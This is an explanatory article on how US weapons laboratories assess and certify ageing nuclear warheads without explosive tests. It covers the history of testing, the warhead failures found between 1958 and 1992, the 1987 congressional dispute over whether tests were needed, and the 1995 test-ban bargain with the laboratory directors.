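# Certifying US Nuclear Warheads Without Explosive Tests

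## How explosive testing supported US warheads until 1992

The United States keeps a stockpile of nuclear warheads but has not detonated one since 23 September 1992. The warheads are decades old, and every year the directors of the three US weapons laboratories must sign letters telling the President whether each type remains safe and reliable. They must also say whether resolving any doubt requires an explosive test, in which a nuclear device is detonated to produce nuclear yield. In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Terry Wallace (2018), then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that the end of testing had posed "an extraordinary challenge".

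How much the United States lost by ending explosive tests in 1992 depends on what the tests were for. Few of them checked warheads already in service.

### The parts of a warhead and how they age

A modern US warhead explodes in two stages. In the first stage, the primary, chemical high explosive squeezes a plutonium core, the pit, until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Energy from the primary then sets off the second stage, the secondary. A primary can therefore explode and still fail if its yield is too low to set off the secondary. The American Physical Society considers such a shortfall the most likely way for the nuclear parts to degrade.

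Most of a weapon's parts lie outside these two stages. The National Academy of Sciences (2002) reported in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that a typical modern weapon has about 6,000 components. They include the circuits that arm and fire the weapon, the neutron generators, and the system that supplies boost gas, which raises the yield of the primary. Engineers can test all of these on the bench or in flight, without a nuclear explosion.

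Age affects every kind of part. High explosives change chemically, electronics degrade, and radioactive decay slowly alters plutonium's structure. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen in the boost gas, decays fast enough that crews replace it on a schedule. Ageing mattered less during the Cold War because the military typically retired a weapon before it was much more than ten years old, according to Sandia Lab News, the Sandia laboratory's newspaper.

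Even so, *Stockpile surveillance*, a 1995 report by Johnson, Keller and colleagues, noted defects in every weapon type that the government then expected to keep until 2000. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* gives a low overall rate historically, less than 1 percent per quarter century, which would imply a characteristic lifetime of more than two thousand years. The article argues against relying on that number because a straight extrapolation does not account for the materials, and small changes might add up nonlinearly until a warhead fails suddenly. The caution seems right, since the average age of the stockpile was bound to exceed anything in the historical record once new designs stopped replacing old ones.

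### Safety and reliability

A laboratory makes two separate promises about a warhead. Safety means that it will not explode by accident. Reliability means that it will give its specified yield when the President orders its use. (Protection against unauthorised use goes by another name, security, as a workshop summary from the Union of Concerned Scientists points out.)

The two promises can conflict. Since 1974 designers have been able to build primaries with insensitive high explosive, which does not detonate when it hits a rigid target at 2,000 feet per second but carries less energy than conventional high explosive. The National Academy reports that some warheads kept conventional explosive because officials judged that an insensitive version could not meet the military requirements.

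The main safety standard for the nuclear parts concerns this explosive, which might begin to detonate at a single spot in a crash or a fire. *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2020) defines one-point safety to mean that, in such a case, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT equivalent "must not exceed one in a million". The National Academy gives the same figures. The probability applies once an accident has set off the explosive, so it does not measure the yearly risk or how often accidents happen.

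No feasible number of trials could establish such a figure directly. To show a failure rate below one in a million with 95 percent confidence, a laboratory would need about three million detonations without a failure. The laboratories instead relied on calculations and checked them with a limited number of tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) classes 88 detonations as safety experiments. One of them, Coulomb-C in December 1957, showed the need for such experiments when it produced a yield of 500 tons.

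An accident might also send current to the detonators and fire the weapon in the ordinary way. For that danger the requirement is a chance of no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Analysts who studied the weapon accidents of the 1950s and 1960s concluded that the electrical systems of the time fell far short of the accident standard. In the early 1970s designers began to introduce a different arrangement:

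- A "strong link", a switch that stays open until someone deliberately arms the weapon, separates the detonators from their power source.
- A "weak link", such as a capacitor that fails predictably in heat or on impact, disables the power source well before the switch can give way.

Designers put two such sets in series and build them differently, so that a single cause is unlikely to make both fail. If each set failed in one accident out of a thousand, both would fail in one out of a million, but only if the failures were independent.

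Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper on how the weapons complex assures safety, notes that no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation has ever occurred, despite numerous accidents and "close calls". That record is reassuring, but there have been far too few accidents to confirm a one-in-a-million figure. The National Academy concluded that the safety of the existing stockpile did not depend on further explosive tests. One-point safety is a property of the design, and the laboratories had already certified it by calculation and testing. Engineers can examine the electrical protections without producing a nuclear yield.

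*DOE Nuclear Weapon Reliability Definition*, a white paper from Sandia, summarises the official measure of reliability as "the probability of achieving the specified yield, at the target". The definition applies throughout the weapon's lifetime and covers every environment it is expected to encounter between storage and the target, "assuming proper inputs".

Analysts calculate this probability from a model that divides the weapon into functional blocks. They estimate from sample tests how often each block works, then combine the estimates with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures in the parts lead to failure of the whole. In the simplest case, where every block must work and the blocks fail independently, the probability is the product of the blocks' reliabilities. Two blocks at 0.99 each would give about 0.98.

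In this calculation, the nuclear parts are given a reliability of exactly 1. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the laboratories have historically certified them to reach the specified yield range with "100 percent certainty", provided that the firing system, neutron generators and boost gas work within their tolerances. A warhead's formal reliability figure therefore reflects only its non-nuclear parts. Because there have never been enough trials to measure the reliability of the nuclear parts, the value of 1 is an expert judgment that the design worked when tested and that the factory copied it closely.

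### What the tests were for

The Energy Department lists 1,054 tests between July 1945 and September 1992, including 28 conducted jointly with the United Kingdom. Some tests involved more than one device, so there were 1,149 detonations in total. The department assigns each detonation a primary purpose.

| Purpose | Detonations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons related (data on nuclear devices) | 890 | 77% |
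| Weapons effects on military systems | 100 | 9% |
| Safety experiments | 88 | 8% |
| Plowshare (peaceful uses of explosions) | 36 | 3% |
| Joint tests with the United Kingdom | 28 | 2% |
| Vela Uniform (detection of underground tests) | 7 | 1% |

The large "weapons related" category includes tests that checked stockpiled warheads but does not list them separately. Most tests in the category helped develop new designs, and others explored weapons physics. Only a small fraction of the warhead designs tested were identical to ones that entered the stockpile.

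The best public evidence on stockpile checks comes from the National Academy, which reported that the laboratories tested about one stockpile system a year in the last decade of testing. The Energy Department's yearly totals show 128 US tests from 1983 to 1992, excluding joint tests, so roughly ten, or 8 percent, were stockpile checks. Even this share overstates how often the laboratories tested old warheads, because all but two of the "stockpile confidence tests" used newly produced units. The Academy thought "production verification" was a more accurate name. The tests mainly showed that the factory had built what the designers intended.

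So few tests cannot support a statistical claim about reliability. One successful test of a warhead type shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the type works more than 5 percent of the time. Ten successes out of ten would raise that lower bound to about 74 percent, but the laboratories never ran ten such trials on one type in that decade. They also did not test each design across the full range of conditions in its military specification. They filled the gaps with computer models, run on machines that were often primitive by later standards.

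More tests would have required considerable work. An engineer on Sandia's arming and firing team worked on 12 tests between 1986 and 1991, and each took three to six months of preparation at the site, according to Sandia Lab News' *Freddie Hidalgo recounts his time working on underground nuclear weapons tests*.

Explosive tests gave the laboratories a check on their experts. Air Force Magazine (2000) described them as the experiment that gave scientists confidence in their calculations and as "the crucial audition period" for weapons designers. A designer who predicted a yield soon learned whether the prediction was right. This check came from more than the handful of stockpile tests, because many tests with other purposes used primaries from the stockpile production line. It is also harder to replace than data on one warhead. The National Academy held that confidence in the nuclear parts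 had always ultimately depended on the informed judgment of competent staff, and explosive tests were one of the main ways staff acquired that judgment.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much the tests did for warheads already in service. The Academy called testing "intrinsically ill-suited to monitor the health of the stockpile" and judged that inspection would reveal problems caused by ageing. Johnson and colleagues, however, list underground tests among the methods that had uncovered problems in stockpiled weapons. The Academy answered that the failures on record had all appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into the stockpile, and that almost all the disputed cases either needed no explosive test to correct or came from too little testing during development. On that evidence, explosive tests were good at exposing mistakes in fairly new designs, but there is little sign that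 anyone used them to track ageing.

### How testing ended

In the last test, Divider, Los Alamos exploded a device of its own design underground in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Wallace counts it as the nation's 1,030th test and Sandia Lab News as the 1,032nd. The Energy Department's total of 1,054 includes the joint British tests.

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill that contained the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. The amendment imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing, strictly limited the number and purposes of later tests, and prohibited underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and 1994, and the United States never carried out the few tests the law allowed.

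The clause about foreign tests is still in the U.S. Code, where *Testing of nuclear weapons* provides that after a foreign test "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea have all exploded nuclear devices since the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. On a plain reading, the statutory ban has therefore lapsed. The treaty has not replaced it, because the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Since then, successive presidents have continued a voluntary moratorium.

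In 1993 the Energy Department set up stockpile stewardship, the program of inspection, experiment, simulation and refurbishment that replaced explosive tests. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires the program to ensure that the stockpile is "safe, secure, and reliable without the use of underground nuclear weapons testing". The program includes subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives on plutonium without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. The moratorium permits these experiments because they produce no nuclear yield.

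### Who judges the warheads

Los Alamos and Livermore are the design laboratories, responsible for the nuclear part of each warhead. Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, and its share is more than 90 percent of all components, according to *Statement of C. Paul Robinson, Director, Sandia National Laboratories* (Robinson, 1999). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees the laboratories and the plants that build and dismantle warheads. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is responsible for strategic nuclear forces, and its commander writes a separate assessment of the stockpile.

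Outside advice has come from JASON, an independent group of scientists that reviews technical questions for the government. Its independence is limited because the client chooses the questions. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organisation critical of the stewardship program, objects in *Stockpile Stewardship* that the Energy Department commissioned a JASON review of the program without asking which parts were necessary.

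The laboratories certify each warhead type and then assess it every year. Clinton called the yearly review "certification" when he announced the requirement in 1995, but officials now call it an assessment. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) explains the difference. Certification is the finding that a warhead type meets its required military characteristics, such as yield, can withstand the environments it is expected to encounter, and fits its delivery system. The laboratories make that finding once, and it stands until they withdraw it or the military retires the type. In the annual assessment, which Congress wrote into law for fiscal year 2003, they determine whether each type still meets the standards to which they certified it, and whether an explosive test is necessary to resolve any problem.

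A warhead therefore keeps its certification by default. Each year, the directors judge whether the ageing and sometimes refurbished warhead in the stockpile is still close enough to the device that worked when tested in Nevada, rather than proving from scratch that it would work.

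## Warheads that passed review and then failed in tests, 1958 to 1992

The laboratories seldom exploded warheads already in service, but some of the results badly surprised the designers. These results are the best public evidence of how often experts misjudge a warhead they have not fully tested.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend explosive tests for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a test ban. The moratorium lasted three years. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, by three Livermore managers (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), gave a detailed unclassified account of how the moratorium affected the stockpile. According to the report, none of the 18 warhead designs in service when the moratorium began had a known problem. Seven more designs entered the stockpile during the moratorium,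 and another ten followed by 1964.

Doubts soon arose about the B28 bomb, one of the first thermonuclear weapons with a boosted primary. More than a third of all tests of such primaries had been checks of one-point safety, but when scientists re-examined the data, they realised that those checks had not covered the worst case. The government slowed production drastically, and Strategic Air Command suspended missions in Europe. According to Livermore's account, the eventual fix was somewhat lucky, because an earlier test had produced data on a safer design that production could switch to.

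The moratorium still allowed some experiments with a nuclear yield. *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) describes "hydronuclear" tests from those years that released no more energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Tests that small could not show whether a warhead would reach its full yield.

The United States resumed full testing in late 1961. Four of the 24 designs then in the stockpile proved to have problems that, according to Miller and colleagues, only more explosive tests could resolve. So did five of the ten designs added by 1964.

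### Four mistaken judgments

In 1959 two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people. The chemical explosive involved was the type chosen for the W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, and it had proved far easier to set off than expected. Los Alamos replaced it with a safer, somewhat less energetic explosive. Because of the moratorium on nuclear tests, the designers had to rely on computer calculations and on hydrodynamic tests, in which they detonate the explosive around a harmless substitute for the plutonium. They were so confident in the new design that they did not test the W52 when the moratorium ended, and it entered the stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos later exploded one, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. The laboratory redesigned the warhead and successfully tested the new version within three months.

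Livermore's W45, used on the Navy's Terrier missile, also entered the stockpile in 1962. Its designers considered it well tested. They could calculate how quickly its radioactive materials decayed, but they misjudged how much the decay would affect the explosion. When they tested a W45 under aged conditions, it gave half its expected yield. Livermore needed five tests to establish the yields of the different versions and a new maintenance procedure.

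When Los Alamos tested an aged B43 bomb, it too gave half its expected yield. Miller and colleagues list seven designs that shared this sensitivity to ageing. They warn that if the moratorium had continued, crews might have followed maintenance procedures that kept weapons in service beyond their useful lives. The shared fault also weakens a common argument for relying on a varied stockpile. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) proposed that if one warhead developed serious problems, the military could often put another on the same missile, but this works only if the substitute does not have the same flaw.

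The W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, failed in a different way. Livermore had not managed to make its primary one-point safe before the moratorium, and could not run the tests needed to develop a better one. The designers instead added a mechanical safety device, an established solution, and were fully confident that the warhead would work. The device later corroded. In many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, it would not complete its arming operation, which meant that many W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Routine inspection revealed this fault without an explosive test, but Livermore needed one to certify the replacement primary.

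These three cases date from a time of hurried work and primitive computers, but the W80, the warhead for the air-launched cruise missile, failed a test after that period had ended. Los Alamos had tested it successfully, modelled it extensively on computers and put it through hydrodynamic tests, including at the lowest temperature in its specification. Just as the warhead was ready for deployment, the laboratory exploded one at that temperature as a final check. The primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield, not enough to set off the secondary. Los Alamos changed the design, and a second cold test succeeded. In 1987 scientists still could not reproduce the failure on a computer from first principles.

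### The dispute before Congress

By the 1980s both sides of the test ban debate were citing these cases. Jack Rosengren had used some of them in an unclassified 1983 study to argue that the stockpile would become less reliable without tests. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Lab, examined that argument in the lab's *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*. In an earlier letter to *Physics Today*, Kidder (1983) had written that warheads could and should be robust enough to maintain without tests, but that he did not know whether the existing ones were.

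In March 1987 Senator Edward Kennedy and five members of the House asked Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to let Kidder do a study for Congress. They wanted to know whether past problems showed a need for explosive tests, or whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and remanufacture would be enough. Batzel agreed, but also arranged for George Miller, who ran the laboratory's defence work, to write a separate report. Livermore gave Congress the two reports, which had opposing conclusions, in October 1987.

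Miller and colleagues concluded that tests were necessary. They wrote that one-third of all designs since 1958 had "required and received" explosive tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases the tests had identified the problem. They thought experienced staff could cope without tests for a while, but that the staff's judgment might start to decay in as little as three to five years.

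Kidder reached the opposite conclusion about the warheads then in service. The abstract of Kidder's report for Congress, Lawrence Livermore National Lab's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, describes the experience with 14 troubled designs as having "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. Mello (1995) quotes Kidder's reasoning at length in *No Serious Problems*, a critique of the laboratories' case for new facilities. Nine of the 14 designs dated from the rush around the moratorium, which had left a stockpile "very poorly tested by today's standards". Kidder also attributed the problems with the other five to inadequate testing. For example, some production warheads differed from the tested prototypes, and others had never been tested under the conditions they would meet on the way to the target.

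Livermore's managers counted 15 designs, and Kidder counted 14. The extra one is probably a warhead the managers called the WXX because they could not identify it in public. Without it, their list has nine designs from around the moratorium and five later ones, as Kidder's does. Kidder and the managers almost entirely agreed on which cases there were but disagreed about what they meant.

A committee that advised the University of California, which managed both design laboratories, reviewed the same history that year. Miller and colleagues report that the committee agreed that confidence in the stockpile would have fallen without tests. It also found that the laboratories now understood ageing well enough to make such problems much rarer, though subtler ones, such as poor performance in the cold, still occasionally appeared.

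### How many judgments were wrong

Livermore's list contains 15 of the 41 designs that the two laboratories had put into the stockpile since 1958, or 37 percent. Six were among Livermore's 16 designs and nine were among Los Alamos's 25. All 15 needed an explosive test after approval, though not always because someone had misjudged the design.

Some cases on the list were not mistakes. Livermore knowingly deployed the W79 artillery shell with less capability than the military had first required, and later tested an improvement. A test dispelled a worry about the WXX's one-point safety. Several Los Alamos designs are on the list because they needed safer primaries or shared the ageing problem, and the published descriptions do not mention a disappointing yield. The W80 did fail, but before it was deployed.

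Livermore's descriptions of the individual cases allow narrower counts:

| What counts as an error | Designs | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The design needed an explosive test after approval, for any reason | 15 | 37% |
| A test showed a lower yield than expected, or a weakness in the cold | 7 (B43, B61, W45, W52, W68, W80, W84) | 17% |
| Many warheads were duds, or the yield was too low for the weapon's purpose | 3 (W47, W52, W80) | 7% |

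The last two rows matter most to someone deciding whether to trust an untested warhead. Even 7 percent is high for weapons whose nuclear parts had a formal reliability of exactly 1. But it does not mean that 7 percent of warheads would have failed, because a design fault can affect thousands of weapons or only those at one extreme of temperature.

All three percentages could overstate or understate how often experts were wrong. They could be too high because the laboratories often tested warheads under harsh conditions or after someone had raised a doubt, and those warheads were more likely than most to perform worse than expected. They could be too low because the laboratories settled most stockpile problems without an explosive test, so any errors in those judgments would not appear in the table. For example, when parts of the W58 corroded, designers chose a remedy based on calculations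 and a similar case in another weapon.

The claim that tests identified three-quarters of the problems is less well supported. Miller and colleagues credit tests with discovering problems in three of Livermore's six designs. To reach three-quarters overall, they must have counted at least eight of the nine Los Alamos designs, including several that were suspected only because of results from other warheads. Their list also has a single column for problems "identified or evaluated" by testing, so it does not separate faults that tests found from faults whose effects tests only measured.

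According to Livermore, explosive tests exposed unexpected weaknesses in three stockpiled warheads, the W45, the W52 and the W84. Fetter's count of only one such discovery therefore looks too low. Fetter argued that in every other case, tests only assessed a possible problem that people had already recognised, and sometimes showed that there was none.

Kidder also compared predicted and measured yields in four groups of tests. Mello reports that the agreement was "remarkably" good, and that Kidder took this as a sign that warheads tolerate small variations in manufacture. Los Alamos had also deliberately built a pit outside its specifications and tested it successfully. Miller's team accepted that first predictions were usually right but thought they were the wrong sample. Designers leave generous margins in the first test of a device. They cut those margins later, when they fit the device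 to a particular weapon, and performance sometimes falls short at that stage.

The US also tested how well its weapon systems withstood the effects of a nearby nuclear explosion. According to Miller and colleagues, these tests had produced surprises in every strategic missile system except the Minuteman II, despite earlier calculations and experiments with simulators.

### Was it only the hurried designs?

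Data on safety defects support Kidder's explanation. *The Nuclear Safety Smokescreen* (Zerriffi and Makhijani, 1996), written for an institute that opposed much of the stewardship program, analysed Energy Department records. Of 38 kinds of safety problem in primaries, 29 were in warheads that went into production between 1958 and 1963. All 38 came from the original design, not from ageing, and about 80 percent were found within four years of a warhead's first production. Fetter describes a similar pattern in the problems in Livermore's report. Two-thirds were design errors, and all of those were found and resolved within four years.

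This pattern is partly due to the number of designs that entered service in those years, and also to when the laboratories tested warheads. Their tests of stockpiled warheads almost always used new units, so a fault that took 15 years to develop had little chance of appearing. The early dates are good evidence that design mistakes show up quickly, but they are weak evidence that faults don't develop later.

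Five of the ten designs added between 1961 and 1964 needed further tests, compared with three of the 11 added after 1970 and still in service in 1987. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. One of the three later cases is the W79, whose limits Livermore knew about in advance.

Two later cases are harder to blame on haste. In one, engineers made several small changes between the last development version of the W84, a cruise missile warhead, and the production version, and judged each change harmless. Livermore then tested a unit that had spent a year in the field and been slightly modified to imitate ageing. The yield was lower than expected, only three years after the final yield test of the development version. The known changes could not explain the loss, either alone or together. Miller and colleagues inferred that the laboratory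 had failed to specify something important.

The other case, the W68, was a warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile. Inspectors found that its chemical explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had already tested during development. It also had to replace some other materials because their suppliers had gone out of business. The rebuilt warhead gave a lower yield than its designers had predicted, and in 1987 they still did not know why.

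The two sides drew different lessons from the W68. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to Rosengren, argued that nobody had needed an explosive test to find or correct the problem. This argument has some merit, since inspection found the decay and the Navy could accept the lower yield. Livermore also acknowledged that it could have kept the original explosive and rebuilt the warheads every five years, at great expense. But the designers had expected the new version to perform better than it did, and they discovered their mistake only through the test.

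Design errors continued even as designers gained experience. The W88, the newest warhead in the stockpile, went into production in 1989. Zerriffi and Makhijani list five design problems in its nuclear stages within the first three years. Three affected its yield and one affected its safety.

### Old designs and new ones

Kidder's case depends on experts recognising a well-tested warhead before it fails. Miller and colleagues argued that no warhead could be "thoroughly tested", because budgets usually allowed fewer than ten explosive tests of a design over its life. They stressed that experts had considered every warhead on their list adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. If people call a warhead "poorly tested" only after it fails, they cannot use that label to decide which warheads to trust.

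Kidder's account of the later failures suggests a standard that people could apply in advance: a production unit of each design should be tested at the extremes it may meet in use. The W80 would not have met that standard before its cold test, and the W52 plainly would not have. After the W80 failure, the laboratories ran cold tests on several other designs and found a milder form of the same weakness in the B61 bomb. Mello judged that by 1995 most and perhaps all of the designs in the stockpile had been explosively tested as production units, with simulated ageing and delivery conditions. Any such standard covers only the conditions designers have thought of, and nobody had singled out cold as a danger until the W80 failed.

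Kidder's argument is stronger for old, unaltered designs. Mello reports Kidder's finding that only the W68 had developed a reliability problem after more than four years in the stockpile, and inspectors found that problem without an explosive test. Miller has since moved much of the way towards Kidder's view and no longer thinks explosive tests are necessary to maintain high confidence in the stockpile. He wrote in 2025 that many of the problems in the 1987 report came from the early development of the modern stockpile and were "extremely unlikely" to recur. Scientists can now explain many of the old anomalies, although no single approach to simulation yet reproduces the whole record of US tests.

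For new or altered designs, the record supports the caution of the 1987 managers. The W52, W68 and W84 all performed worse than expected after changes that experienced people had considered safe, and the designers in two of those cases had modern tools and recent test experience. Kidder agreed that changes were the danger, and wanted remanufactured warheads to use the original materials. According to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 study was positive about maintaining warheads without tests but gave many warnings about changing their nuclear parts. Miller would allow changes that stay well within the range of past tests and leave enough margin. Much of the later argument over replacement warheads has been about how far that range extends.

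Designers' confidence is also an unreliable sign that a change is safe. Los Alamos put off testing the W52 because its scientists were so sure of their redesign. Fetter warned in 1992 that a test ban might make overconfidence worse, since scientists with no data to prove them wrong may grow more confident in their theories, especially if the colleagues who most value experimental proof leave. Miller now considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories.

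## The test ban bargain with the laboratory directors, 1993 to 1999

For decades the laboratories had told Congress that they needed explosive tests to maintain the stockpile. When President Clinton sought a permanent test ban, he wanted the laboratory directors' support. The Senate would have to approve the treaty, and senators were bound to ask the directors whether the stockpile could be maintained without tests. The yearly assessment resulted from the bargaining that followed.

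### The tests Clinton gave up

The 1992 law allowed up to 15 more tests. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, wanted to carry them out to better prepare the laboratories for a ban. Hecker wrote that the administration ruled them out "for policy reasons", in a letter printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). In a July 1993 newspaper article reprinted in the same volume, James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, protested that the national security and foreign policy departments had unanimously recommended new tests only months earlier.

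The laboratories and Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons work, spent the next two years designing the stewardship program. Hecker remembered August 1995 as a low point, when staff at Los Alamos were discouraged, some of the best had left or were about to, and the government had no firm plans for making new pits or tritium. Los Alamos therefore had strong reasons to want a large, long-term program, whatever happened to the treaty.

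Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva were arguing about how small an explosion the treaty should ban. For 18 months the United States had wanted to exempt hydronuclear tests, whose yield is at most a few pounds of TNT equivalent. The Pentagon wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons.

### What very small tests could show

The government had asked JASON whether such tests were worth having. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, reviewed the test history, performance and ageing of every warhead type that the United States planned to keep. The government released their unclassified summary a week before Clinton made his decision. They had high confidence in the existing warheads, and their view of further tests depended on the yield:

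| Yield | What a test could show, according to JASON |
|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | At best, that a warhead is one-point safe, which needed no further confirmation |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting, "a partial and possibly misleading" guide to performance |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn, which gives some confidence in the full yield |
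| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether the repair of a very serious fault works, with the primary at full yield and the secondary ignited |

Hydronuclear tests fared worst because keeping the yield so low requires drastically changing how the primary implodes. The device tested would then be quite different from the warhead in the stockpile.

The 500-ton tests were harder to rule out. They could help to check a primary that a factory had rebuilt with slightly different materials, but only if the laboratories kept testing for as long as the factory kept rebuilding primaries. A few years of tests would improve the theory and the computer codes but provide no evidence about parts made later. Drell and colleagues pointed out that a permanent right to such tests would turn the ban into a treaty that only limited the size of tests.

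Drell and colleagues preferred to widen each warhead's performance margin, which they defined as the gap between the lowest yield expected from the primary and the lowest yield needed. Crews could do this quite simply, for example by adjusting the amount of boost gas or replacing it more often. They also warned the laboratories against "improvements" that might make a warhead less reliable. Like Kidder in 1987, Drell and colleagues blamed past failures mainly on inadequate design work, and were persuaded that the laboratories had since corrected those problems.

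The directors put a somewhat higher value on small tests than JASON did. In 1997 Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, told the Senate that tests with yields of a few pounds would help to check models of warhead safety, and that 500 tons was the lowest useful yield for checking performance. But Tarter thought, as JASON did, that such tests would be of little use without a strong stewardship program to interpret them.

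### The decision of August 1995

On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "zero yield" treaty, with no exemption for small tests. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Robert Bell of the National Security Council explained how the administration had settled the dispute. He said Pentagon officials, none of whom had proposed routine tests, were worried about the roughly ten years before the main stewardship facilities would be ready. If a fault in an indispensable warhead forced the laboratories to re-engineer the whole design in that time, they would want to test the new version at about 500 tons.

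The White House saw little chance that other countries would agree to that figure. France had just indicated that it would accept zero, while Russia was insisting on tens of tons. Clinton instead promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test in such an emergency. JASON's figures also supported this choice on technical grounds, since a repair serious enough to need a test might require a yield twenty times the Pentagon's limit.

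Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, gave the fullest account of how the directors came to agree. Paul Robinson, who became director of Sandia in 1995, recalled that they told the President they would take on the task but could not guarantee success, because they still did not understand important parts of weapons physics. White House officials then asked, "What would it take to get you on-board?" They offered one provision after another, and these became the six safeguards that Clinton attached to the treaty:

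- **A:** a long-term stewardship program.
- **B:** modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
- **C:** the ability to resume explosive tests.
- **D:** research on better ways to detect other countries' tests.
- **E:** wider intelligence on foreign nuclear activity.
- **F:** readiness to withdraw from the treaty if the United States could no longer certify a critical warhead.

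Robinson insisted that the directors had supported a zero-yield ban only together with these safeguards. Clinton (1995) made their support sound firmer in his announcement, *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, where he said that the Energy Secretary and the directors had "assured" him that the country could meet the challenge without tests. When a Senate committee later asked what the directors had promised, Reis replied more cautiously that they had called stewardship the best chance of maintaining the stockpile under a ban, provided that Congress and the administration kept supporting it. Clinton also acknowledged in the announcement that the program might fall short, and he gave that as the reason for the safeguards.

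### How Safeguard F worked

Robinson called Safeguard F "the most important concession by far". The directors had kept insisting that a serious fault might appear before stewardship was mature enough to deal with it, leaving them powerless unless they could test. Robinson wrote that the White House agreed, "somewhat to our dismay". This is an odd way to describe winning a concession. It may only mean that the directors were surprised, but it might also mean that some of them had expected a refusal, which would have given them a reason not to support the ban.

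Under the safeguard, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy would take advice from the directors, the commander of STRATCOM and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. If the Secretaries then told the President that they had lost a high level of confidence in the safety or reliability of a warhead type they considered critical to deterrence, the President "would be prepared", in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty under its "supreme national interests" clause and carry out whatever tests were necessary.

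Yearly certification provided a regular occasion for this procedure. The directors' letters went into a report that the two secretaries had to send the President, so a director could not stay silent about a doubtful warhead. Robinson described the purpose of Sandia's contribution narrowly, as telling the government whether the laboratory had found any problem that would take a nuclear test to resolve. The directors and the White House also agreed that Congress would see any dissenting reports, though Robinson was still asking senators to put that into law four years later.

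Robert Barker, a former weapons designer and Pentagon official who was then an assistant to Livermore's director, doubted that the procedure would ever lead to a test. He told the Senate in 1997 that the wording committed the President only to consider testing. A decision would also come after a public debate, during which the whole world would know that the United States had a major problem with its warheads. Tarter estimated that preparing a test would then take two or three years. A director with a borderline case might well hesitate to start this process, although that is an inference from the incentives and nobody has documented such a case.

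Four years after the bargain, the directors had still not defined when they would ask for a test, although the bargain's most important protection depended on that threshold. In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999), John Browne, who had succeeded Hecker at Los Alamos, asked what the "tripwire" would be and how the laboratories would know that a problem was beyond their other tools. He admitted that they did not yet have definitive answers.

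### What the laboratories received

The first two safeguards meant money and new facilities. By 1997 the stewardship program's budget exceeded $4 billion a year. Reis (1999), in *Statement of Dr. Victor H. Reis*, asked Congress for about $4.5 billion for fiscal year 2000. Ellis (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*, reported that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson put total spending since 1992 at $28 billion. The laboratories got some of the world's fastest supercomputers and began work on a powerful X-ray machine at Los Alamos and a giant laser at Livermore.

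These totals overstate what the directors' support cost, because they include inspecting and repairing warheads, which the country would have had to pay for under any policy. The money fell short of what the laboratories had been led to expect. Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, reported that every year the program had received less than it requested. Robinson complained that none of the officials who had negotiated the safeguards were still in their posts, and that budget staff answered the laboratories' requests with "everyone needs more money".

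The directors presented the program as what it would actually take to do without tests. Hecker explained that factories could no longer make some parts exactly as before, because some materials were no longer available and manufacturing processes had changed. The laboratories therefore had to understand how a slightly different part would behave, which they could not learn from an occasional explosion. Drell and colleagues likewise thought the country needed the program "whether or not sub-kiloton tests are permitted". Even Barker, who opposed the treaty and wanted tests to resume, called the plan "brilliant" and urged the Senate to fund it fully. Barker's employer stood to benefit, but he can hardly have backed the plan as part of a deal to accept a ban that he rejected.

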